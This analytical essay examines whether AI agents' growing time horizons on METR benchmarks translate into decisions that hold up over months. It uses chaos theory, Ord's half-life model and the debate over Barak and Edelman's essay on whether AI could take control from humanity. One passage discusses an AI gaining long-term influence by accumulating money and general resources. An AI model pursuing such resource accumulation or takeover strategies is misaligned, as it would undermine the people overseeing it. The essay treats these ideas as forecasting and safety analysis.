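Luck can matter less over a longer period. Suppose an agent's price earns an average of $2,000 a week more than a typical manager's would, and chance gives that weekly difference a standard deviation of $5,000. The agent succeeds if its price has earned more in total by the time the company judges it. After *n* weeks, the expected lead is $2,000 × *n*, while the chance variation is only about $5,000 × √*n*, so the lead grows faster than the variation. But if a competitor copies the price after four weeks, the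 expected lead stays at $8,000 while the chance variation keeps growing.

| Judged after | Success if the advantage lasts | Success if it ends after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 66% | 66% |
| 4 weeks | 79% | 79% |
| 26 weeks | 98% | 62% |
| 52 weeks | over 99% | 59% |

In the last column, the success rate drifts towards 50% but never falls below it. It would fall below 50% only if the decision did harm later, for example if the low price started a price war in the fifth month. An agent that beats a typical manager at first therefore reaches its consequence horizon when later harm cancels the early gain. Bad luck alone can't cause this, but it could make an agent miss a fixed profit target, since even the best price could fall short in a recession.

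Success can provoke competitors to respond, so their responses aren't just another kind of luck. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. A discount that works because nobody else offers one will stop working once competitors notice and match it.

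Small errors are the subject of chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences at the start grow roughly exponentially. If an initial error ε doubles every *m* days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts for

*L* = *m* log₂(*E*/ε)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the level at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately adds two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20.

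The doubling period varies widely between systems. AI Impacts puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days. Errors in predicting neural activity typically grow almost threefold in less than a second, while errors in predicting the movement of rock in the Earth's mantle probably take at least 100,000 years to grow that much. Judging how predictable an outcome is therefore requires knowing what kind of process produces it, as well as its span in months.

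### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that unpredictability limits how much a better planner can gain. They wrote in late 2022 about whether AI systems could take control from humanity, but their argument applies to distant outcomes in general.

Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term work. Producing software, a scientific paper or a bridge design is short-term work, because people can evaluate the product on its own merits. Devising a strategy for a company or a country is long-term work, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. The distinction is therefore close to one of outcome span, although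 they also consider a plan's complexity and the number of people it involves.

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that the returns to information-processing ability diminish as the horizon grows. Predicting events further ahead takes more skill, but those events are also inherently more uncertain. At some point, even the most sophisticated forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb, so greater ability helps most at medium range. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will be able to devise and carry out strategies lasting years, but they doubt that AI would have much of an advantage over people in doing so.

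Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could understand the reason and measure the result. The AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that resembles sacrificing a queen in chess, where the only justification is a vast tree of possible moves and replies. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly and would benefit only if it followed it to the end. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable.

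In the discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Barak added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones. For example, suppose a plan depends on 21 independent guesses about the future, each with a 90% chance of being right. The plan works about 11% of the time if every guess has to be right, but almost always if only 11 of them do.

In Barak and Edelman's account, short-term systems would write the code, simulate the effects of possible decisions and optimize the details once people had set the strategy. An AI strategist would have to compete with people who had this help, and Barak and Edelman don't think its advantage over them would be decisive.

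They also expect distant outcomes to be hard to learn from. If a system gets a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with *H*. With a 2% risk at each step, 36% of attempts would survive 50 steps, but only about one in 24,000 would survive 500. Learning over long periods looks nearly impossible if, as this calculation assumes, nothing before the end indicates whether an attempt is going well. In the same discussion, one commenter mentioned the opposing view that almost all long tasks provide plenty of early feedback to those who know what to look for.

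### What the critics said

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors scored an average of 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2. If processing information were the key to long-term leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range.

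Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied that almost nothing follows from these figures. Chief executives also need experience and other abilities that the tests may not measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidates. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay and that good evidence was very hard to find. The same table gives some support to the opposite view, because chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the largest group. Christiano did agree that AI would probably have its greatest comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions.

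Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, information about the starting point eventually disappears. Today's weather, for example, is almost useless for predicting whether it will rain on a given day next year. But wealth and technology have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed range, so Kosoy saw ample room for better long-term planning. Barak answered that a fairly simple forecast captures the predictable part of such growth and that the rest is noise in the long run. Kosoy remained doubtful and said that faster processes help to steer slower ones, so planners can start with the slow processes and work back to the fast ones.

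Kosoy's objection is a good reason to think that early decisions can have lasting effects, but those effects may not be foreseeable. Growth compounds mistakes as well as good choices. In CEO-Bench, which has fixed rules, a few early choices had lasting effects, but the researchers found those choices only by trial and error.

Another participant pointed out that a small advantage in prediction can matter a great deal in a conflict or a market. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might choose a better moment to attack. Diminishing returns in accuracy therefore may not lead to diminishing returns in results. But the advantage exists only near the limit of what anyone can predict. If one side can forecast the weather 12 days ahead and the other can forecast it 10 days ahead, the first side gains nothing when it has to choose a date a year in advance.

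Another objection was that a human leader can take in only a limited amount of information. One commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos could read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day, most of them summaries, while an AI chief executive could work directly from tens of millions of times as much information. Short-term systems could summarize the data for a human, but the summaries might omit patterns that appear only in the details. If the systems also made the decisions, the human would contribute little. However, the AI chief executive's advantage would be in understanding the company's present state. How far ahead that helps depends on how quickly present conditions stop being useful for predicting future ones.

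AI Impacts agrees with part of the argument but suggests a correction. In a chaotic system, *additional* intelligence brings less benefit, but the best possible performance doesn't necessarily take less skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can take great skill. AI Impacts thinks this makes the gap between people and a far more intelligent AI smaller than one might expect, but doesn't show that the gap is close to zero. This seems the most defensible version of the claim, though it doesn't establish how large the gap is for any particular decision.

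### Forecasts at longer lead times

Weather forecasts provide a long record of how accuracy changes with lead time, the period between a forecast and the event. In the historical data that Barak and Edelman reproduce, better technology has improved forecasts considerably, but accuracy still drops sharply as lead time increases. Detailed numerical models work best from days to weeks ahead. AI Impacts notes that past the point where the weather becomes unpredictable, detailed models do worse than historical averages.

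Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting follows a similar pattern. They cite advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to concentrate on questions of medium difficulty. More effort adds little when a rule of thumb already gives nearly the right answer, or when even sophisticated models do no better than chance. But more distant outcomes aren't always harder to predict. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will still be shining in a million years, while most forecasters can't predict next week's share prices.

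Testing the claim about diminishing returns requires comparing skilled forecasters with a simple baseline on the same quantities at several lead times, not just measuring raw accuracy. Suppose the baseline's average squared error is 0.20 at every lead time, and an expert's is 0.10 a month ahead and 0.18 a year ahead. The expert removes half of the baseline's error at a month but only a tenth at a year. If Barak and Edelman are right, a much more capable AI would also beat the baseline by a wide margin at a month and a small one at a year. CEO-Bench can't test this, because all the agents' cash forecasts were for four weeks ahead.

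Forecasts of this kind measure how well someone can predict events they don't try to influence. An agent that can intervene may not need to predict nearly as far ahead.

### Steering with short forecasts

*You can't predict a game of pinball*, a LessWrong post, argues that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. Nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond a few bounces, so the post concludes that players can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But it also says that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it rarely enters the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

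In the main reply, a commenter takes this as a refutation, since players don't have to predict a hundred bounces if they can regain control after each shot. The commenter also recalled that a game-playing system, either AlphaZero or MuZero, became worse at predicting the results of professionals' Go games once it passed a certain strength. If so, a system can get better at winning while getting worse at forecasting other people's games.

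According to the same reply, fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. Hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems can contain it because they react quickly. A laboratory in Japan built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors without modeling its opponent's mind. A high-speed camera detects the shape the person is making, and the hand responds in time.

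The earlier formula for growing errors can be extended to show how this works. Suppose an agent reviews the situation every *v* days, using information that is *l* days old. An error of size ε doubles every *m* days. To keep the situation under control, the agent needs to be able to correct an error as large as

ε × 2^((*v* + *l*)/*m*)

If errors double every two days, daily reviews with fresh information require corrections of about 1.4ε. Reviews every ten days require 32ε. Daily reviews with information that is ten days old require about 45ε, so frequent reviews help little if the information is old.

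The formula doesn't include the total length of the project. An agent that can always make large enough corrections could in principle keep a system on course for years, even if its forecasts were useless after ten days. In the discussion of his essay, Barak similarly expected a self-driving car to get from New York to Los Angeles by dividing the trip into many short stretches. He expected AI systems that run for long periods to work in pieces that each make visible progress.

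Such corrections also add work, so an agent that succeeds by reviewing a price every week for a year hasn't shown a one-year consequence horizon for half-hour decisions.

### When correction fails

Some decisions can't be corrected. A company that has guaranteed its price for six months can watch the sales figures every day but can't change the price in response. In other cases a correction is possible but too weak. Cutting the price won't win customers back if a competitor has brought out a much better product.

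Early feedback can also be misleading. In CEO-Bench, the savings from cutting customer support arrive well before the cancellations, so an agent that reviews its results weekly would initially see reason to cut further. To correct this, the agent needs an early sign that correlates with the later result, such as the number of unresolved complaints. Someone choosing a research direction may have no such sign for years.

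Even an unbiased signal may be too noisy to act on. In the pricing example at the start of this section, the better price is behind after one week about a third of the time, so a manager who dropped every price that was behind at the first review would reject the better one that often. Waiting makes the signal clearer, but any real mistake has longer to grow in the meantime.

Delayed effects also make overcorrection likely. If sales respond to a price cut only after a month, a manager who sees no change in the first week may keep cutting the price. By the time customers respond, the price is far too low. The manager would do better to review the price less often, or to forecast how long customers take to react.

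Finally, reacting quickly helps only after an agent or its supervisors notice that something is wrong. The agent that renamed its own account had dozens of later turns to correct the mistake, and OpenAI had weeks to notice the Medicare incident.

An agent's speed is therefore most useful where the outside world also responds quickly. An agent can adjust an online advertisement within seconds of seeing new clicks. If a customer's contract renews annually, the agent sees only one renewal decision a year from that customer, however fast it works.

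### Keeping options open

A planner can also prepare for an unpredictable future by holding resources that are useful in many situations, such as cash, spare capacity or machines that can make several products. Suppose a factory can buy a specialized machine that earns $3 million if demand shifts to one product and nothing otherwise, or a flexible machine that earns $2 million either way. The specialized machine earns more on average only if the chance of that shift is greater than two-thirds. When the factory's forecast is less certain than that, the flexible machine is the better choice, and the factory doesn't need to know which product will sell.

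One participant in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI system could influence the distant future without exceptional foresight by accumulating money and other widely useful resources, then deciding how to use them when an opportunity arose. One of the essay's authors asked why such a system would do this any better than people with short-term AI systems, who could accumulate resources too. The objection is fair, since a strategy that requires little foresight gives little advantage to those with more foresight. But it doesn't show that the strategy fails, because an agent that was better at earning money in the short term could still end up with more influence later.

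In the factory example, staying flexible means giving up the extra million dollars that a correct bet on the specialized machine would have earned. A competitor that forecasts demand well, or guesses right, can use that money to expand. Waiting also uses up cash. The models that were best at avoiding bankruptcy in CEO-Bench still lost most of their money, so they ended with fewer options than they started with.

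Resources held in reserve also don't help if the key step takes too long. If a factory takes two years to build, even a company with plenty of cash has to commit two years before it gets any output, when it may not be able to tell whether customers will want the product. Training specialists and running long clinical trials also require early commitment. Such decisions depend on a distant forecast, and the people or agents making them may get only one chance.

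Events can also make supposedly general resources much less useful. A change in the law might prevent a company from spending its cash on a planned acquisition, and a shortage might leave every competitor trying to buy the same chips. Holding several kinds of resources reduces this risk, but choosing which to hold still requires predicting which futures are likely.

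## What the doubling trend implies about consequence horizons

Reacting sooner, keeping options open and avoiding irreversible mistakes all help with distant outcomes, and a more capable agent may well be better at all three. On METR's chart, agents' capability has grown at an exponential rate. We can't infer from this trend whether the span over which their decisions remain sound grows at the same rate, or at all.

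### How fast the time horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period, the time horizon of the best models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Estimates based on newer models give shorter doubling times.

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019–2025, all three task suites | 207 days |
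| 2023–2025, without the single-step tasks | 172 days |
| Since 2024, METR's January 2026 table for Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |
| Later readings | about 4 months |

The 89-day figure dates from before March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, about the same update, says that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days, close to the four months Newsroom America gave in November. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

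The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short and the doubling time could change, but this possible bias has not been tested.

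Forecasts also depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and reach a horizon of one working month after 4.8 years. Halving the starting value would delay that by only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. A forecast of consequence horizons would likewise depend mostly on their growth rate, which nobody has measured.

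There are signs of a further speed-up in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points on a general index of AI capabilities correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If Anthropic's index works similarly, improving twice as fast would halve the doubling time. But METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

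### One month of work

People interpreted AI progress in terms of human working time before METR began measuring it that way. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a "*t*-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat people at looking up facts and justifying an opinion, and a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals and reviewing scientific papers. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at supervising large projects, making scientific discoveries and carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup.

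Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. In the comments, he made what he called a very haphazard guess that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. That means doubling about every five and a half months, which is not far from the rate METR later measured on a much narrower range of tasks.

The *t* in this scale is working time, but the startup example also involves outcome span. An investor could judge a month's work on a startup at the end of the month, by whether it has a product and a first customer, or five years later, by whether the company has survived. Ngo's definition doesn't specify which, so two people could agree that a system is a one-month AGI and still disagree about whether its companies would last.

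Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using one month as the threshold in their forecast. The first is that, according to Ngo's list, a system that meets the one-month standard would outperform humans at founding startups, writing large applications and making discoveries. The second is that new employees typically start to produce value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background knowledge as a person does, and then do work that depends on it.

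Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gives a central estimate of mid-2029 for the first AI with a one-month horizon. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion section ends the range in mid-2030. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues, there is a 50% chance that such an AI arrives in 2027 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues add that this would be a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI.

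The comparison with a new employee overlooks the time it takes for decisions to have results. Someone who has worked at a company for a month has read the documents and also seen what came of the first week's decisions. An agent that works four times as fast as a person, day and night, would finish a month of work (167 hours) in less than two days. It could read all the same documents, but it would see very few of the results of its decisions in that time.

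A reader of Ngo's post compared summarizing a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Each might take a person a month, but the reader expected language models to manage the summary soon and the design never, because the designer has to build up a large set of new concepts over the month. Ngo agreed that tasks of equal length wouldn't all become possible at once, but expected them to become possible closer together than people would otherwise think. Differences in outcome span could also cause tasks of the same length to become possible at different times.

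### Skills that long work and long spans share

The trend could plausibly carry over to distant outcomes, because some of the skills behind it are useful there too. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and better adaptation to mistakes. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted code in the wrong place, made things worse with several attempted repairs, then dropped that approach and rewrote the whole file. A manager whose discounts keep failing must also be able to abandon a plan. Newer models also did much better on tasks where they had to defeat an opposing strategy, a skill with an obvious use in competitive markets.

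The evidence on seeking information is less encouraging. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that documented a programming interface. The agents usually guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after getting an error. In another task, they tried one text encoding after another, although a standard command would have identified the right one. These models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may be more careful. But a wrong guess does little harm when an error message appears within a second, so an agent can reach a long time horizon without losing the habit. If an agent guesses wrong when setting a price for six months, it may not find out until a customer leaves.

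Ngo also distinguished making a plan from carrying it out. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would write effective multi-step plans better than any human, while the best humans would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. He added that writing down plans is of limited use, since the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again.

Another argument for carry-over is that people rarely spend a month on a project without waiting for a colleague, a supplier or a first group of users. METR notes in its January clarifications that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, unlike the tasks in its suite. If evaluators measured time horizons on projects that included these waits, an agent that succeeded would have produced results that held up for a month or more. The time horizon and the consequence horizon would then partly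 measure the same thing. But longer tasks don't necessarily include waiting. MirrorCode's largest programs would take an engineer weeks to rebuild, but hidden tests score an agent's version within hours of the agent starting work.

Finally, companies tend to give wider responsibilities to agents that have handled narrow ones well. An agent in charge of a price for six months can keep adjusting it, unlike one asked for a single recommendation. At half an hour a week, the adjustments add up to 13 hours of connected work, and an agent with a one-hour time horizon would probably make a mistake somewhere in it. A longer time horizon can therefore extend the period an agent manages by letting it make more corrections.

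So far, such mandates seem to be limited. METR heard at Anthropic that AI mainly assists with research there rather than contributing fully autonomously, though Infobae reports signs that the autonomous share will soon grow. Reliability may also hold companies back. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs less help tends to fail in more complicated ways.

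### Reasons to expect a separate trend

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a rising time horizon shows only that agents have improved at handling what happens inside the task. Even for work with quick results, time horizons depend heavily on the type of task. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Expensive freelance programming jobs should take longer than cheap ones, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of such jobs, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

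METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, which gives some support to the idea that growth rates generalize across domains even though the time horizons differ. However, an evaluator can check a mathematics answer or a computer-use task almost immediately, so these comparisons cover different subjects but only short outcome spans.

Data from inside companies suggest that the estimated level of the time horizon can be far too high even for ordinary research work. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because employees who know a project finish its tasks several times faster than METR's contractors would. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor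 of up to ten. His figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

How companies train agents is a more direct reason to expect a difference. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning that rewards successful outcomes. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm. A developer can run 12 rounds of trial and adjustment in a day if each attempt takes two hours, but only two in a year if each takes six months to judge. Running thousands of copies at once gives more examples in each round but doesn't shorten the wait for the next one. Ngo made the same point about data in 2023, and it is one reason to train agents in simulated businesses, to the extent that these resemble real ones.

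Commenters on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* disagreed about how much training on long tasks agents would need. One expected that AI systems good at everything people can do in 2,000 seconds (about half an hour) would quickly generalize to much longer work with a little extra training, rather than needing a great deal of training on long tasks. The fast growth of time horizons since then is some evidence for his view. But his view is about generalizing from short work to long work, and an agent could do that well without learning anything about which prices hold up for a year.

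Even a very large time horizon would leave much unclear. Kwa thinks his own question about a three-year horizon has no right answer. If the agent gets the same feedback from a manager as a human employee would, the manager makes some of the corrections, so a good result reflects the foresight of both. If the agent does the project alone, it has to notice every problem itself. Neither reading determines how much calendar time the project takes. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, which an agent four times as fast as a person could finish in about two months of continuous running, but only if it never had to wait. Projects that people spread over three years usually involve waiting.

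### Ord's half-life model

How much the delay matters can be worked out more precisely with a model of why agents fail at long tasks in the first place. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Radioactive atoms behave similarly: an atom that hasn't decayed yet is as likely to decay in the next minute as it ever was. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and the chance of success on a task with human completion time *t* is

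*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the time horizon. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 71% of eight-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, which is why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't simply do two days' work by repeating the performance.

A chain of equally risky steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, would produce such a curve. If that is what happens, agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord regards the fit as only indirect evidence for this explanation.

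The model fits METR's data fairly well. Ord drew exponential curves over the success rates of six agents and judged that they matched about as closely overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. His curves have one adjustable parameter instead of the two in METR's. He didn't run a formal statistical test, and says someone should.

The model also makes a more specific prediction, that 80% horizons should be 0.32 times as long as 50% horizons, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. However, Kwa and colleagues found ratios between one-quarter and one-sixth across the agents they tested, all below the prediction. This counts against the model, though less than it would if the errors in these ratios were independent.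 All the agents attempted the same tasks, so an unusual set of tasks would distort every ratio in the same direction.

Ord suggests that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, an explanation that would keep the basic idea. If an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of its tasks and 32 hours on the other half, averaging the two success curves gives a 50% horizon of about six hours and an 80% horizon of about 80 minutes, a ratio of one to 4.5. That ratio is within the measured range, even though each kind of task follows Ord's model exactly.

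People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would under a constant risk of failure. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant risk, their success rate would be about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes. Averaging people of different ability could also produce this pattern, as averaging different kinds of tasks can.

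The choice of curve matters most for tasks well beyond an agent's time horizon. For the invented agent with an eight-hour horizon, METR's formula predicts success on 23% of 32-hour tasks, and Ord's model predicts 6%. The curves also differ at high reliability. In Ord's model the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 64-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 55 minutes. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon if horizons double every seven months. If they double every four months, the lag would be about two years. Companies that wait for very reliable agents before widening the agents' mandates would therefore be responding to progress made years earlier.

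Ord measures a task by the minutes a person would need to do it, so time spent waiting for the result adds no risk. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore fail at a half-hour pricing decision about 2% of the time. The failure rate would be the same whether the company judged the price an hour or a year later, which can't be right for most real prices.

### Adding a risk that grows with calendar time

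The model becomes more realistic with a second source of failure. The following extension is an illustration and doesn't come from Ord or METR. Let *m* be the outcome span over which outside events alone would halve the chance of success, even if the agent made no mistakes in the work. If the two risks are independent, the chance of success is

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × 2^(−*s*/*m*)

where *s* is the outcome span. Success falls to one half when

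*t*/*h* + *s*/*m* = 1

The work uses up part of the total and the delay uses up the rest. Solving for *s* gives the consequence horizon for work of length *t*:

*s* = *m*(1 − *t*/*h*)

A task with a human completion time of eight hours, such as a detailed pricing plan, takes up half of an agent's 16-hour time horizon. If *m* starts at 90 days, the other half allows a delay of half of *m*, or 45 days. The table shows how the allowed delay changes as the time horizon doubles, under three assumptions about *m*.

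| Time horizon | *m* stays at 90 days | *m* gains 20 days per doubling | *m* doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 45 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| 32 hours | 67.5 days | 82.5 days | 135 days |
| 64 hours | 78.75 days | 113.75 days | 315 days |
| 128 hours | 84.4 days | 140.6 days | 675 days |

If *m* stays at 90 days, the first doubling of the time horizon adds 22.5 days to the consequence horizon, the second adds 11.25 and the third adds less than six. Kwa and colleagues argue that an AGI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. With *m* fixed, even an infinite time horizon would give a consequence horizon of only 90 days.

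Short decisions benefit even less. For a half-hour decision, the agent with the 16-hour time horizon already has a consequence horizon of 87 days, and two doublings of the time horizon extend it only to 89 days, because the length of the work was not what limited it. This is the relevant case for the pricing example.

If *m* doubles whenever the time horizon does, the consequence horizon grows without limit, and for long tasks it at first grows faster than the time horizon. But *m* can't keep doubling for long in most kinds of business. Twelve more doublings would take four years at the recent rate and would raise *m* from 90 days to about a thousand years. The middle column shows a more modest possibility, suggested by chaotic systems, where each doubling in measurement accuracy extends a forecast by a fixed amount. After the same 12 doublings, *m* would be 330 days.

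Which assumption is closest depends on the outside events. If decisions fail because the agent overlooked a warning sign or left no margin for bad luck, a better agent would make these mistakes less often and *m* would rise, but if they fail because of a new law or invention that nobody could have foreseen, *m* might barely change. It also depends on the standard of success. *m* would probably be longer for an agent that only has to match a competent manager than for one with a fixed profit target, because a recession hurts the manager's price as well.

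Assuming a constant risk per day is a simplification that treats every failure as permanent. This suits a goal like keeping a service running without interruption better than it suits profit, because a company can be losing money on day 30 and be very profitable by day 500, as happened with one agent in CEO-Bench. An agent that has to beat a typical manager can also become more likely to succeed over time, as luck averages out.

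The formula can include corrections too. If the agent spends half an hour a week reviewing its price, the work grows with the span, so *t* = *s*/14, with *t* in hours and *s* in days. The reviews should also make outside events less harmful, so this example raises *m* from 90 days to 360. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon could then manage the price for 138 days, and one with a 64-hour horizon for 257 days. Quadrupling the time horizon nearly doubles the span, whereas it made almost no difference for the single decision. The doubling trend is therefore most likely to lengthen the spans agents can manage in jobs where they can keep correcting what they started. Even with these reviews, the span can't exceed the new *m* of 360 days.

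### Why METR's results barely constrain *m*

METR's results can't show which column of the table is right. In its suite, the outcome span is roughly the run time, and run times are too short for any plausible *m* to make a visible difference. Consider an agent with a 16-hour time horizon that takes two hours over an eight-hour task:

| Assumed *m* | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 70.3% |
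| 90 days | 70.7% |
| 10 years | 70.7% |

Even the difference between ten days and ten years is only about 0.4 percentage points. A gap that small would equal one standard error only after more than 12,000 runs of such tasks. METR evaluates a model with about a thousand runs, spread over tasks of every length.

More runs wouldn't solve the problem, because the two durations rise together. If an agent always works *k* times as fast as a person, its outcome span in days is *t*/(24*k*), and its success falls to one half at a measured time horizon *H* given by

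1/*H* = 1/*h* + 1/(24*km*)

The data determine *H*, but many combinations of *h* and *m* produce the same *H*. With *h* at 16 hours and *k* at 4, *H* is 15.97 hours if *m* is 90 days and 15.7 hours if *m* is ten days. METR's confidence intervals for recent models run from a few hours to dozens of hours, which is much wider than that difference, so *H* in practice estimates *h* and contains almost no information about *m*.

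Even if someone could estimate *m* from the suite, it would be the wrong *m*, because METR's task environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Outside events therefore do almost no harm, however long a run lasts. If agents took weeks over these tasks, the results would show only how they cope with weeks of work in such an environment. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November extend the measurement of *h*, but they would provide evidence about *m* only if customers, competitors or other outside changes could spoil the result.

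Estimating *m* requires judging the same decisions on two or more dates. For example, if an agent's half-hour decisions succeed 78% of the time after 30 days and 39% after 120 days, outside events have halved its success rate in 90 days, so *m* is 90 days. Repeating the measurement with each new generation of models would show whether *m* grows along with the time horizon.
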